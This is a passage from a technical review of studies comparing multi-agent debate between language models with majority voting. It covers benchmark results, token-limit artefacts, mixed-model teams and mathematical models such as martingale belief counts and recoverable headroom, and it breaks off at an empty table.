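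Two of the seven benchmarks are new here. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in HH-RLHF, it predicts which of two texts human raters found more helpful or less harmful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Debate is scored after two exchanges in which every agent saw every other agent's response.

| Benchmark | Qwen, single | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, single | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
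|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| MMLU formal logic | 49.0 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
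| Average | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

For Qwen, voting beats debate by 3.1 points on average, entirely because of the arithmetic benchmark. Without it, debate averages 73.4% and voting 73.2%. If GSM8K, which also tests mathematics, is excluded too, debate leads by 70.3% to 69.1% on the five non-mathematics benchmarks. Llama's gap on those five is about as large but favors voting, by 66.1% to 64.7%.

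Professional medicine and CommonsenseQA come closest to testing factual knowledge, and on both, the better method again depended on the model. With Qwen, debate got three more medical questions right than the vote, out of 272, and eight more CommonsenseQA questions, out of 300. With Llama, the vote got nine more medical questions right and 16 more on CommonsenseQA. Choi and colleagues also tested a sparser debate in which each agent saw fewer peers, which reduced debate's deficits with Llama to five and seven questions. Debate and voting both beat a single answer for both models on both tests, so having several answers helped much more consistently than exchanging them did.

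The formal-logic scores are less certain than they appear, because Choi and colleagues report results for the same Qwen debates in two tables, and four of the formal-logic figures differ between them. The two-exchange debate scored 55.6% in one table and 52.4% in the other, a difference of four questions out of 126. The vote scored 54.0%, so whether debate beat it depends on which table is used. The HH-RLHF scores are weak evidence either way, since random guessing would score 50%.

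#### Why arithmetic is so different

A single copy of Qwen solved 81% of the arithmetic problems. After two exchanges, the copies individually solved only 49%, but a vote over their answers was right on 76%. Agents that have read one another's answers usually end up right or wrong together, so their vote should score about as well as they do individually. The large gap here suggests that many of the revised responses contained scattered errors or no readable answer at all. The limit of 512 tokens per response may have cut some of them off. Whatever the cause, the result is weak evidence that debate makes models worse at arithmetic, and it has no clear bearing on factual accuracy.

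Choi and colleagues found that the software used to extract final answers can change whether debate or voting scores higher. Their agents had to put the answer in a fixed format at the end of the response. With that format, Qwen scored 88.7% on GSM8K in debate and 94.0% by voting. With the extraction rules from the 2023 debate study instead, it scored 75.3% in debate and 67.0% by voting.

The older rules sometimes failed to find a correct answer in the text. Debate may have lost fewer correct answers this way because each revision gave the model another chance to state its answer in a form the rules could recognize. This casts some doubt on the gains in mathematics that Du and colleagues reported, although their models were different. The problem matters less for MMLU, where the software only has to find a letter.

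### Nine answers from each of 23 models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* compared debate and voting with exactly the same number of answers and used many more models. Each of its 23 open models answered the same 100 questions per test alone, in a debate between three copies that wrote three answers each, and in nine independent attempts followed by a vote. In a fourth condition, the debaters took on characters. The scores below are percentages averaged over the models.

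| Test | Alone | Vote over nine | Debate | Debate with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5 | 62.8 | 60.8 | none |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.1 | 54.9 | 54.3 | none |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |

On MMLU, debate adds 6.6 points to a single model's score, but voting adds 6.9. On CommonsenseQA, voting leads debate by 2.3 points, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if the two methods were equally good across models. The researchers conclude that debate's advantage over a single model comes from sampling several answers.

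Debate beat the vote on MMLU for 12 of the 23 models, lost for seven and tied for four. The average still favours the vote slightly because one small model, VibeThinker-1.5B, scored ten points lower in debate. On CommonsenseQA, the vote won for 16 models and debate for three. But every model answered the same 100 questions, so testing more models does not reduce the risk that those questions happened to suit voting. The researchers acknowledge that drawing a second set of questions changed which differences were significant.

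Comparing debate and voting with a model working alone probably exaggerates the benefit of both. As in the biography test, only the lone model's opening prompt asked it to double-check its answer. One Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 49% on MMLU in debate but 17% alone. Random guessing would score 25%, which suggests that software could not read many of the model's answers when it worked alone. This model accounts for 1.4 points of the average 6.6-point gain. Comparing debate with voting avoids this problem, since both begin with the same kind of answer.

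### Revising alone, or reading about other problems

Comparing debate with a vote tests whether debate beats drawing more samples, but voters don't revise their answers as debaters do. The self-correction test by Bertalanič and Fortuna included revision. Their teams had ten agents, and every agent answered three times. Debaters read shortened versions of their nine peers' reasoning before each revision. Self-correction also ended with a vote over ten final answers, so it too had the benefit of pooling answers across a team.

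Self-correction beat debate on hard MMLU questions, apparently because reading peers' answers to the same question hurt accuracy. Agents given long prompts full of other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems did about as well as agents that revised alone. They scored 65.0% with Qwen and 65.3% with Ministral, against 60.7% and 62.0% for debate, so prompt length can't explain debate's lower scores. With Llama, agents given unrelated reasoning scored 43.7% and debate scored 45.0%, a gap too small to mean much.

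The size of the effect is doubtful. Each model answered the same 100 hard MMLU questions in three runs, and the published significance tests treat these as 300 separate questions. Qwen scored 63%, 65% and 54% in debate, and 68%, 64% and 68% in self-correction, so most of the six-point gap comes from the 54% debate run.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 also removed the gap. Self-correction fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, while debate rose from 60.7% to 61.7%. The evidence that peers' answers do harm is weaker than the headline figures suggest, but there is no sign that they reliably help.

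The result is worse for debate when token use is counted. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single Qwen agent a larger token limit and told it to consider each option carefully and verify its answer. It matched self-correction's 66.7% on hard MMLU questions using 619 tokens per question. Debate used 17,401 tokens, 28 times as many, and scored six points lower. A single Ministral agent with the same instructions scored 70.0%, eight points higher than the debating Ministral team. The instructions differed from those in the other conditions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of peers, but it suggests trying a better prompt before running a debate.

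### False gaps from length limits

A debate's prompts grow in every round. When the transcript fills a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can handle at once, the model has no room left to write an answer. The software then records an empty response, which counts as wrong. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that this had happened to five models that reason at great length. In one set of debates between seven agents, at least 93% of the final responses were empty.

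In the original runs, debate scored 1.84 points lower than voting, averaged over models, tests and team sizes. Some debates had run out of space, and after the researchers repeated those runs with a larger window, the gap was 0.06 points. Running out of space therefore accounted for nearly all of the deficit. The table of results above uses the corrected runs.

On GPQA, debate beat voting by 3.2 points when a software error limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens per answer, a tenth of what the researchers intended. Independent attempts at hard questions often ran out of tokens, while debaters could finish early by building on their peers' answers. With the full allowance, debate scored 0.6 points lower than voting (95% confidence interval for debate minus voting, −2.2 to +1.0).

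The MMLU-Pro scores may still include errors caused by cut-off answers. One Qwen model scored 78% alone but 53% in debate, and a smaller one scored 72% alone but 61% in a nine-answer vote. Debate and voting don't normally lower scores this much, so cut-off answers are a likely explanation. The two-point lead for voting on MMLU-Pro is therefore less reliable than the near-tie on GPQA.

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran into the same problem. With a limit of 350 tokens per response, Ministral scored 40.7% in debate and 67.0% in self-correction on hard MMLU questions. Reading peers' reasoning led the agents to write longer responses, and 82% of the final responses in debate were cut off before stating an answer. When they raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the gap fell from 26 points to three.

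Debate and voting usually differ by only a few points, and a limit that cuts off one method's answers more often than the other's can easily produce a difference that size. If an older study doesn't report how many answers were empty or unreadable in each condition, readers can't tell whether the difference came from the exchange between models or from how the software handled their answers.

### Different characters and different models

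Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so debate may fail because the agents are rarely able to correct one another. Researchers have tried to make the agents differ more by giving copies different personas and by using different models in the same debate.

Giving the models characters to play mostly lowered their scores. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* created 50 eccentric characters and, for each model, picked the three that the model represented as most different. These teams scored 73.9% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 78.3% for plain debate. Teams of three nearly identical characters did even worse, at 7.3 points below plain debate, so clashes between characters don't explain the drop. Among teams with characters, variety helped a little, and the most varied teams scored 2.9 points higher on MMLU than the most uniform ones.

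The researchers suggest that playing any role uses up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. A simpler possibility is that the roles were bad instructions. They include a financier who judges everything by its return on investment and an infant who can't yet speak.

Choi and colleagues used more sensible roles, casting Qwen agents as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer for the medical questions. With these roles, accuracy after two exchanges of debate rose from 80.5% to 84.2%, and the vote's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.4%, which left debate ahead by five questions out of 272. Suitable roles may therefore help with specialised knowledge, but most of the improvement was already present in the opening answers.

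#### The case for mixed-model teams

Different models have learned from different data, so they are less likely to share a misconception. Zhang, Cui and colleagues made this argument in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which criticised how researchers evaluate debate and urged them to combine different models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* reports that earlier work supports this mixing more consistently than any other explanation for debate's gains.

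But a vote also benefits from different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, a vote among them is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

The vote gains 8.4 points without any exchange between the models, so a study has to compare debate with a vote among the same models to show that mixed teams benefit from debate.

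*Beyond Symmetric Agents* compared debate with voting for 80 teams of three models. Each team debated over three rounds, and the vote used nine independent answers, three from each model. Averaged over the arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA tests, debate scored 88.4% and voting scored 89.4%. The difference before rounding was 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and it was 0.93 points on a second set of questions. Debate and voting scored practically the same on MMLU, but debate scored 1.6 points lower on CommonsenseQA.

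Mixing models did help some weak or middling teams. In 19 cases, they beat their own best member by at least ten points on a knowledge test after debating. In those cases, voting among the same models improved on the best member by even more, an average of 16.4 points compared with 13.5 for debate. Someone with several small models would do well to combine them, but could use a vote instead of a debate.

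Debate compared slightly better with voting when teams were larger or stronger. Teams of five agents drawn from four models tied with their 15-answer votes overall. When the duplicated model was the weakest of the four, debate beat voting on MMLU by 2.8 points (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.6). This was debate's only clear win in 20 comparisons of mixed teams on single tests, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Of the 80 three-model teams, the eight with only strong models also did better in debate than in voting, by 0.44 points averaged over the four tests. Teams with two weak models and one middling one did worst, scoring 2.9 points lower in debate than in voting.

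These results weaken the case for mixed-model debate but do not rule it out. The models were all fairly small, the agents only read one another's answers, and no agent had information that the others lacked.

### A result in favour of debate

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that debate scored higher than voting with two newer small models. Four copies of a model debated, and the researchers took a vote after the third exchange, when the copies had written 16 answers. They compared this with a vote over 20 independent answers. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% and voting without debate 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%.

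Each average gives equal weight to eight test sets of very different sizes. The largest has 739 competition mathematics problems, while five are subjects from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, with only 60 questions each. On one of these small sets, which covers moral questions, Qwen scored 50% in debate and 30% by vote, a difference of 12 questions. Because the set counts for an eighth of the average, those 12 questions account for 2.5 points of debate's 3.2-point lead.

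The vote's 30% score is hard to trust. Zhao and colleagues later repeated the plain debates five times with different random seeds, and Qwen averaged 67.7% on the same 60 questions, with little variation between runs. The original debate scored 50%, although they list the same sampling settings for it. Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The researchers did not repeat the vote, so it is unclear whether it would still score 30%.

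Without the moral questions, debate still leads voting, but by less. When the remaining questions count equally, Qwen answered 1,328 of 1,625 correctly in debate and 1,307 by vote, a lead of 1.3 percentage points. Compared with voting, debate produced 11 more correct answers on competition mathematics, 11 more on GPQA and one more across the four remaining MMLU-Redux subjects, but two fewer on a second mathematics test. OLMo's lead falls to half a percentage point when all questions count equally, because debate did worse than voting on both mathematics tests and better on GPQA, accounting and computer science.

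For factual questions, the most interesting results are on GPQA, where debate beat the vote by 3.2 points with Qwen and 3.8 with OLMo on 346 questions that require specialised scientific knowledge. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found no such advantage on GPQA across 23 models after it corrected the token limit. Zhao and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per answer on GPQA, the same limit that had put independent answers at a disadvantage in the other study. Their models may write shorter answers, so the limit may not have had the same effect, but a count of unfinished answers would help to settle this.

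The wording of the debate prompt is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers told agents to verify their own answer against their peers' answers and to name the most important disagreement. When they replaced this with an ordinary instruction to compare solutions and revise, plain debate with Qwen averaged 78.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 77.9% under the original prompt.

The study mainly concerns a different method, in which the researchers select slightly altered copies of a model to complement one another and run the agents on them. A vote over altered copies selected for their scores on training questions averaged 75.5% with Qwen, higher than plain debate between unaltered copies. The vote also scored 70% on the moral questions. As with mixed-model teams, more varied opening answers made a plain vote more accurate.

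### Rounds and tuning

More discussion seldom helps after the first exchange. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* tested ten mixed-model teams for up to five rounds. Their accuracy rose from 84.6% in the opening vote to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked at 81.0% after one exchange and fell to 78.6% by the end. These figures don't compare debate with voting on the same number of answers, because each round adds three more.

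Choi and colleagues found that scores fell when debates continued beyond two exchanges. Qwen's debates averaged 73.8% across their seven benchmarks after two exchanges, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. They cite *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of several group decision rules, as also finding that additional rounds lowered performance.

When a central agent gathered the responses and wrote each update, Qwen's average dropped to 65.5% after two exchanges, mostly because its mathematics scores fell. According to Choi and colleagues, *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) found that debate was no better than advanced single-agent methods and was sensitive to its settings.

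Given this sensitivity, supporters of debate can reasonably reply that a poor result may reflect poor tuning. But tuning can also inflate debate's measured accuracy. A researcher who tries nine versions and reports the best one on the same questions will tend to pick a version that scored well partly by chance, while a plain vote has little to tune beyond the number of samples and the temperature. Qwen's 73.8% is the best result from the nine debate versions that Choi and colleagues tested, and the vote still averaged 76.9%. A fair test would choose the settings on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another.

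### Stronger models and questions without options

Most of these experiments use models that can run on a single computer. The few results from larger models in the same studies are mixed and involve small differences:

- With three GPT-4 agents, Choi and colleagues measured 87.9% for debate after one exchange and 87.2% for the vote on CommonsenseQA, and identical scores on HellaSwag.
- With Qwen2.5-32B, they measured 94.0% for debate and 94.3% for the vote on GSM8K.
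- With the same Qwen model on a harder version of GSM8K, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured 58.6% for debate and 63.0% for self-correction.
- With Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate beat the vote by one point on MMLU and tied on CommonsenseQA.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* hints that stronger models make better use of debate. For the ten models that scored at least 80% on MMLU when answering alone, debate beat voting by an average of 1.4 points and never did worse, while for the other 13 it lost by an average of 1.6 points. On CommonsenseQA, voting did slightly better than debate even for the models that scored at least 80% alone, but its lead was much smaller than it was for the weaker models.

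A better model may be better at recognising a good argument. However, six of the ten models belong to the Qwen and Nemotron families. On GPQA, the faulty token limit had cut short these families' independent answers. If that limit also applied on MMLU, it would have lowered the vote's score there too.

The researchers chose small models partly because strong ones make few mistakes on these tests, which makes any difference between methods hard to detect. If two methods' verdicts differ on a share d of n questions, and the true difference in accuracy is small, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(d/n). For a strong model, d might be 4%, which gives a standard error of two percentage points with 100 questions. A one-point advantage would need about 1,600 questions to reach two standard errors. Harder questions would be a better solution than weaker models, because they would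 give strong models more room to improve, and results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones.

Multiple choice also makes the task easier because the correct answer is always among the options. A model only has to recognise it, and can't hallucinate a date or drug target that isn't listed. In free text, the models may never produce the right answer, and their wrong answers can be spread across many inventions instead of concentrated on one letter. That could help a vote, since even a fairly rare right answer might be the most frequent one. It could also help debate if agents recognise a correct name when a peer mentions it.

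## Mathematical models of when exchange can help

In most experiments that give debate and voting the same amount of compute, the two score about the same. Several research groups have built mathematical models that explain why and show what an exchange of answers would need to do to beat a vote. These models are simple enough to check by hand, and their implications depend on whether a language model is more likely to answer a question correctly or incorrectly.

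### Beliefs as counts

Choi and colleagues treat an agent's belief about a question as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, or (3, 2) for short. Its belief in the right answer is 3/5 = 0.6, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. Each answer it reads adds one to the matching count.

Now let five agents with these counts debate. Each reads all five opening answers, its own included. On average three of the five are right, so the counts become (6, 4) and the belief is still 0.6. A particular debate can turn out better or worse than that:

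| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 0.8 |

Multiplying each new belief by its probability and adding up the results gives exactly 0.6. The same holds for any starting counts. If the counts add up to s and the belief is p, the count for the right answer is ps. Reading n answers adds np right ones on average, so

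expected new belief = (ps + np) ÷ (s + n) = p

Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value is always its present value. After five rounds, some teams' beliefs will be above 0.6 and others' below, but the average will still be 0.6.

The larger an agent's counts, the more firmly it holds its belief. Agents at (3, 2) and (30, 20) both have a belief of 0.6, but five right answers would raise the first to 8/10, or 0.8, and the second only to 35/55, or 0.64.

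### What a vote does with the same answers

A majority vote over the five opening answers is right whenever at least three of them are right. From the table, the probability of this is 34.6% + 25.9% + 7.8% = 68.3%. Voting therefore turns a slight lean towards the right answer into a larger advantage without any exchange.

Voting amplifies a lean towards the wrong answer just as much. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a vote over five answers is right 31.7% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that a vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of agents grows, but they assume that the right answer is the one the model is most likely to give. Their guarantee is also weak for small teams. With two options at 60% and 40%, the general formula requires more than 50 agents, and a version for small teams guarantees only that five agents will be right at least 9.5% of the time.

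The martingale theorem concerns each agent's belief, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a vote after the debate. In this example, all five agents share one of the beliefs in the table after one exchange, and each answers again. A vote over the new answers is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less often than the opening vote, because the agents now share a belief and an unlucky set of opening answers misleads all of them. The debate produces ten answers in total, five before the exchange and five after. A vote over ten independent answers, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be right 73.3% of the time.

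The important case for uncertain questions is a mixture, where a model leans towards the right answer on some questions and a wrong answer on others. Suppose it answers correctly 60% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single answer is then right half the time on average. A majority vote of five agents is right 68.3% of the time on the first half and 31.7% on the second, so it also averages 50%. A hundred agents would do no better on average. If the model leans towards the right answer on 70% of the questions instead, a vote of five gains 3.3 percentage points over a single answer.

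Debate by counting can't do better than the vote on this mixture, because both use only the popularity of each answer. To improve on questions where popularity doesn't indicate the right answer, agents need some other sign of which answer is true. They might find an error in an argument, or one agent might be more confident for good reason.

### Do beliefs stay flat in real debates?

Choi and colleagues tested the theorem by measuring how often individual agents were right after each round, before any vote. They describe the results as "essentially flat". Their published figures start after the first exchange, so the table below adds the accuracy of a single answer for comparison. All figures are percentages for five copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

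| Test | Single answer | After one exchange | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| MMLU formal logic | 49.0 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 72.9 |

Accuracy on the two knowledge tests rises slightly, while accuracy on formal logic falls by almost nine points between the first exchange and the fifth. The largest change on GSM8K comes in the first exchange, which the published trajectory leaves out, though unreadable answers may account for much of that change. With Llama 3.1-8B, individual accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 67.7% for a single answer to 73.1% after two exchanges, while on professional medicine it fell from 74.4% to 69.8%.

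Even if average accuracy stayed the same during debate, that would be weak evidence that agents count answers as the theorem supposes, because agents that simply adopt the majority's answer could produce the same result. Their individual accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3% on questions where the model is usually right, and fall from 40% to 31.7% on questions where it is usually wrong. With equal numbers of each, the average would stay at 50%, although the agents' beliefs had changed on both kinds of question.

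Copying the majority would also explain Llama's rise in accuracy on CommonsenseQA. A vote over its opening answers scored 78.0%, and individual agents' accuracy rose towards that figure without exceeding it.

A proper test of the count model would group questions by how often the model answers them correctly before debate, then check each group. The count model would be wrong if, on questions the agents usually got wrong at first, debate improved their answers more than revising alone did.

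### Agents that weigh arguments

In the count model, each answer adds one to the count, whether it comes with a proof or is a guess. Zhao and colleagues tested whether real agents behave this way. They took saved debates whose opening answers included at least one right and one wrong answer, and changed only what one agent read from its peers. They used two language models and two tests, with 50 debates for each pairing of model and test.

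On GPQA, a correct peer response that included its reasoning shifted the agent's probabilities about as much as two short messages that only endorsed the right answer. On MMLU-Redux, it shifted them more than three such messages did. So agents don't give every answer the same weight. Unequal weighting alone doesn't help them find the truth, because they could give the same extra weight to a well-written wrong response.

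In a better test, some agents read correct reasoning and others read wrong reasoning of the same length. The researchers had removed every statement of the answer from both. If agents can't tell good arguments from bad, the wrong reasoning should do as much harm as the correct reasoning does good, but it did much less harm. Judging from the published averages, correct reasoning multiplied the odds of the right answer by at least five in all four combinations, while wrong reasoning lowered the odds slightly in one and left them unchanged or higher in the other three.

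This is direct evidence against the assumption that agents respond only to numbers. But even wrong reasoning sometimes helped, so part of the benefit may come from having relevant text to work from, whether or not it is correct. The uncertainty is also large. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA, the 95% interval for the difference between help and harm runs from 1.3 to 12.3 on a logarithmic scale.

Zhao and colleagues also report that agents' accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5% after they read three messages supporting the right answer. This is weak evidence of judgement, since agents that only counted messages would improve too.

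The count model also allows no benefit from reconsidering alone. Choi and colleagues show that an agent's expected belief stays the same when it rereads only its own answer. But when Hao and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o reconsider alone, the vote improved by about one point, so a second look can evidently add some information that the counts leave out.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds such a term to the model, a "private critique" that each agent forms after reading the debate. Belief in the right answer then rises on average if the critique favours that answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does. Training agents on debates is meant to produce such critiques.

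Zhao and colleagues derive the same condition for any extra evidence:

share of the new evidence that supports the right answer > current belief in the right answer

The threshold is much easier to meet on questions the model gets wrong. Suppose checking the arguments adds eight counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one. An agent that starts at (3, 7) moves to (11, 9), and its belief in the right answer rises from 0.30 to 0.55. An agent that starts at (9, 1) moves to (17, 3), and its belief falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The same fairly good checker therefore helps on questions the model usually gets wrong and does harm on those it usually gets right. In theory, this favors using debate selectively, if there is a way to identify the right questions beforehand.

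### Agents with different beliefs

The theorem also requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical copies that all see one another's answers meet this condition, but teams of different models generally don't. Teams in which each agent reads only its neighbours' answers generally don't either, although Choi and colleagues found that they departed from it only slightly.

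Suppose a weak agent with counts (2, 3) debates a stronger one with counts (4, 1), and each reads both answers. The weak agent's expected belief rises from 0.40 to 0.46 and the stronger agent's falls from 0.80 to 0.74, so the average remains 0.60. Choi and colleagues prove that the average expected belief stays the same in any mixed team where every agent reads every answer and all agents hold their beliefs equally firmly.

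The average belief can rise if the stronger agent is also firmer. With counts of (8, 2) in place of (4, 1), the stronger agent's belief falls only to 0.77, and the average becomes 0.61. The average falls if the weaker agent is the firmer one. Exchange between different models can therefore help only if the more accurate models tend to be firmer.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this link into the update by giving confident answers more weight. For the five agents at (3, 2), the expected belief after one exchange rises from 0.60 to 0.68 if right answers carry twice the weight of wrong ones, but falls to 0.51 if wrong answers carry the double weight. Weighting by confidence therefore breaks the martingale, and whether it helps depends on how well calibrated the agents' confidence is.

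Zhu and colleagues also propose starting the debate with more varied answers. The system generates more answers than it needs and keeps those that differ most. They prove that this raises the chance of success, assuming that success never becomes less likely as the number of distinct answers grows. The proof relies mostly on that assumption, which may not hold.

In the Sotorasib example, suppose seven of ten samples give the correct answer, G12C, two give G12D and one gives a third mutant. Three random picks would include 2.1 correct answers on average. The three most varied picks always include exactly one, so the selection loses a useful majority. But if only one of the ten samples is correct, three random picks would include it 30% of the time, while the varied selection always would. Selecting for variety suits questions on which the popular answer is wrong, but the agents still have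 to recognise the right one.

### Keeping right answers fixed

Choi and colleagues also ran debates designed so that the theorem would not apply. In their "oracle" variant, once an agent gives the right answer, it keeps that answer for the rest of the debate, while agents with wrong answers continue to revise. After five exchanges between Qwen copies, average accuracy across the seven benchmarks rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote. On professional medicine, the variant scored 89.0%, compared with 79.4% for the vote.

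No real system could do this, because it needs the answer key. The result shows how much debates lose when agents abandon right answers, but it exaggerates what better arguments could achieve, because some of the oracle's gain comes from repeated guessing. An agent that guesses at random on a two-option question is right half the time. If it may guess again after every wrong answer and must keep a right one, its accuracy rises to 75% after one more guess and 98% after five more.

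The variants that don't need the answer key use the previous round's majority answer instead. In one, agents keep their answer if it matches that majority. In another, they adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. After two exchanges, both averaged about 76% accuracy, better than ordinary debate at 73% but no better than the vote. The count model would predict this, since these rules add no information beyond how popular each answer is.

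### Recoverable headroom

A vote can fail even when one of the agents had the right answer. Zhao and colleagues call the share of questions where this happens *recoverable headroom*. It separates two requirements that the count model treats as one: some agent must produce the right answer, and the group must then choose it over a more popular wrong one.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) notes a similar requirement in a 2025 proof by another group. The proof shows that debate can outperform a majority vote, but it assumes an "initial correct seed" and other conditions, so it doesn't contradict the martingale theorem.

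Zhao and colleagues split the gain from debate into the questions it rescues and those it spoils:

gain over the vote = (headroom × recovery rate) + (never surfaced × new-answer rate) − (vote right × damage rate)

"Never surfaced" is the share of questions on which no opening answer was right. Take 100 questions:

| Opening answers | Questions | What debate does | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote is right | 70 | spoils 4% | −2.8 |
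| An agent is right but the vote is wrong | 12 | recovers 40% | +4.8 |
| No agent is right | 18 | finds 5% | +0.9 |
| Total | 100 | | +2.9 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 72.9%. The gain is fragile because the vote is already right on most questions. It shrinks to 0.1 points at a damage rate of 8%, and at 10% debate lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. Each additional percentage point in the damage rate cancels the gain from almost six points in the recovery rate. For debate to help, agents must therefore rarely abandon right answers, even if they often rescue a correct minority.

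For ordinary debates between four copies of Qwen3-4B, Zhao and colleagues measured average headroom of 7.4 points, a recovery rate of 53%, a new-answer rate of 10% and a damage rate of 5%. After five exchanges, debate had gained 2.3 points over the opening vote. (Multiplying the average rates gives 1.9, because the rates vary between tests.) The test-by-test results show where the gain came from:

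| Test | Opening vote (%) | At least one agent right (%) | Headroom (points) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.1 | 67.6 | 20.5 | +4.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 68.3 | 76.3 | 8.0 | +4.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 80.4 | 83.5 | 3.2 | +0.8 |
| AMC12 (mathematics) | 91.1 | 94.3 | 3.2 | +1.9 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 91.3 | 93.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Debate produced the largest gains on the two tests with the most headroom, which also depend most on specialised knowledge. Across 20 combinations of test and team, the correlation between headroom and gain was 0.77. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the 20 combinations reuse the same five tests. Headroom and gain are also both measured from the same opening vote, so a vote that is low by chance raises both.

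That problem also affects comparisons between teams. Zhao and colleagues ran two teams of slightly altered Qwen copies on MMLU-Redux. One team gained 4.0 points over its opening vote and finished at 76.3%. The other gained only 1.3 points but finished at 76.7%, because its opening vote was more accurate.

The opening vote is also a baseline that takes little compute, since it uses four answers and the debate then writes 20 more. Some of the headroom consists of two-to-two ties, which a fifth independent answer could settle. Asking a judge to settle the ties at the start added only 0.4 points, and the debate state after five exchanges scored a further 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.2). So the agents' revisions improved the answers, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading peers' answers from that of reconsidering their own.

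Headroom can overstate what debate could gain on the questions where a model knows least. If four agents guess at random among four options, at least one of them is right 68% of the time and their vote is right 25% of the time. The 43 points of headroom come entirely from chance. A correct minority answer is useful only if someone can tell that it is correct, and an agent that guessed right has no better reason to defend its answer than one that guessed wrong.

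Experiments could refute the claim that gains follow headroom, but not the formula itself, which only sorts and counts questions. The claim already has an exception. With OLMo-3-7B on MATH500, right answers were available, giving all four teams between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom, but the agents failed to use them, and every team scored lower after debate than in its opening vote.

### The cost of reading

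Both the count model and the headroom formula treat reading as free. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, work out what happens when each agent has a fixed number of tokens for reading and reasoning together. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, fixed instructions take c and each peer's message takes m, then an agent in a team of n has

room to reason = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

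An agent in a vote reads no messages and keeps the last term for its own reasoning.

How much the lost room matters depends on the length of a typical solution. Nguyen and colleagues cut single agents off at different lengths and measured their accuracy. It stayed near zero until the agents had room for a solution, rose steeply and then levelled off. They fit this with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = ceiling × gᵏ ÷ (gᵏ + g₀ᵏ)

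Here g is the room to reason, g₀ is the room at which accuracy reaches half its ceiling, and k sets the steepness. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the ceiling is 49.9%, g₀ is 437 tokens and k is 3.7. With a window of 2,500 tokens, questions of 258 tokens and messages of 320, the curve gives these results:

| Agents in the debate | Room to reason (tokens) | Predicted accuracy of one agent (%) | Rise in the ceiling needed to match a voter (points) |
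|---|---|---|---|
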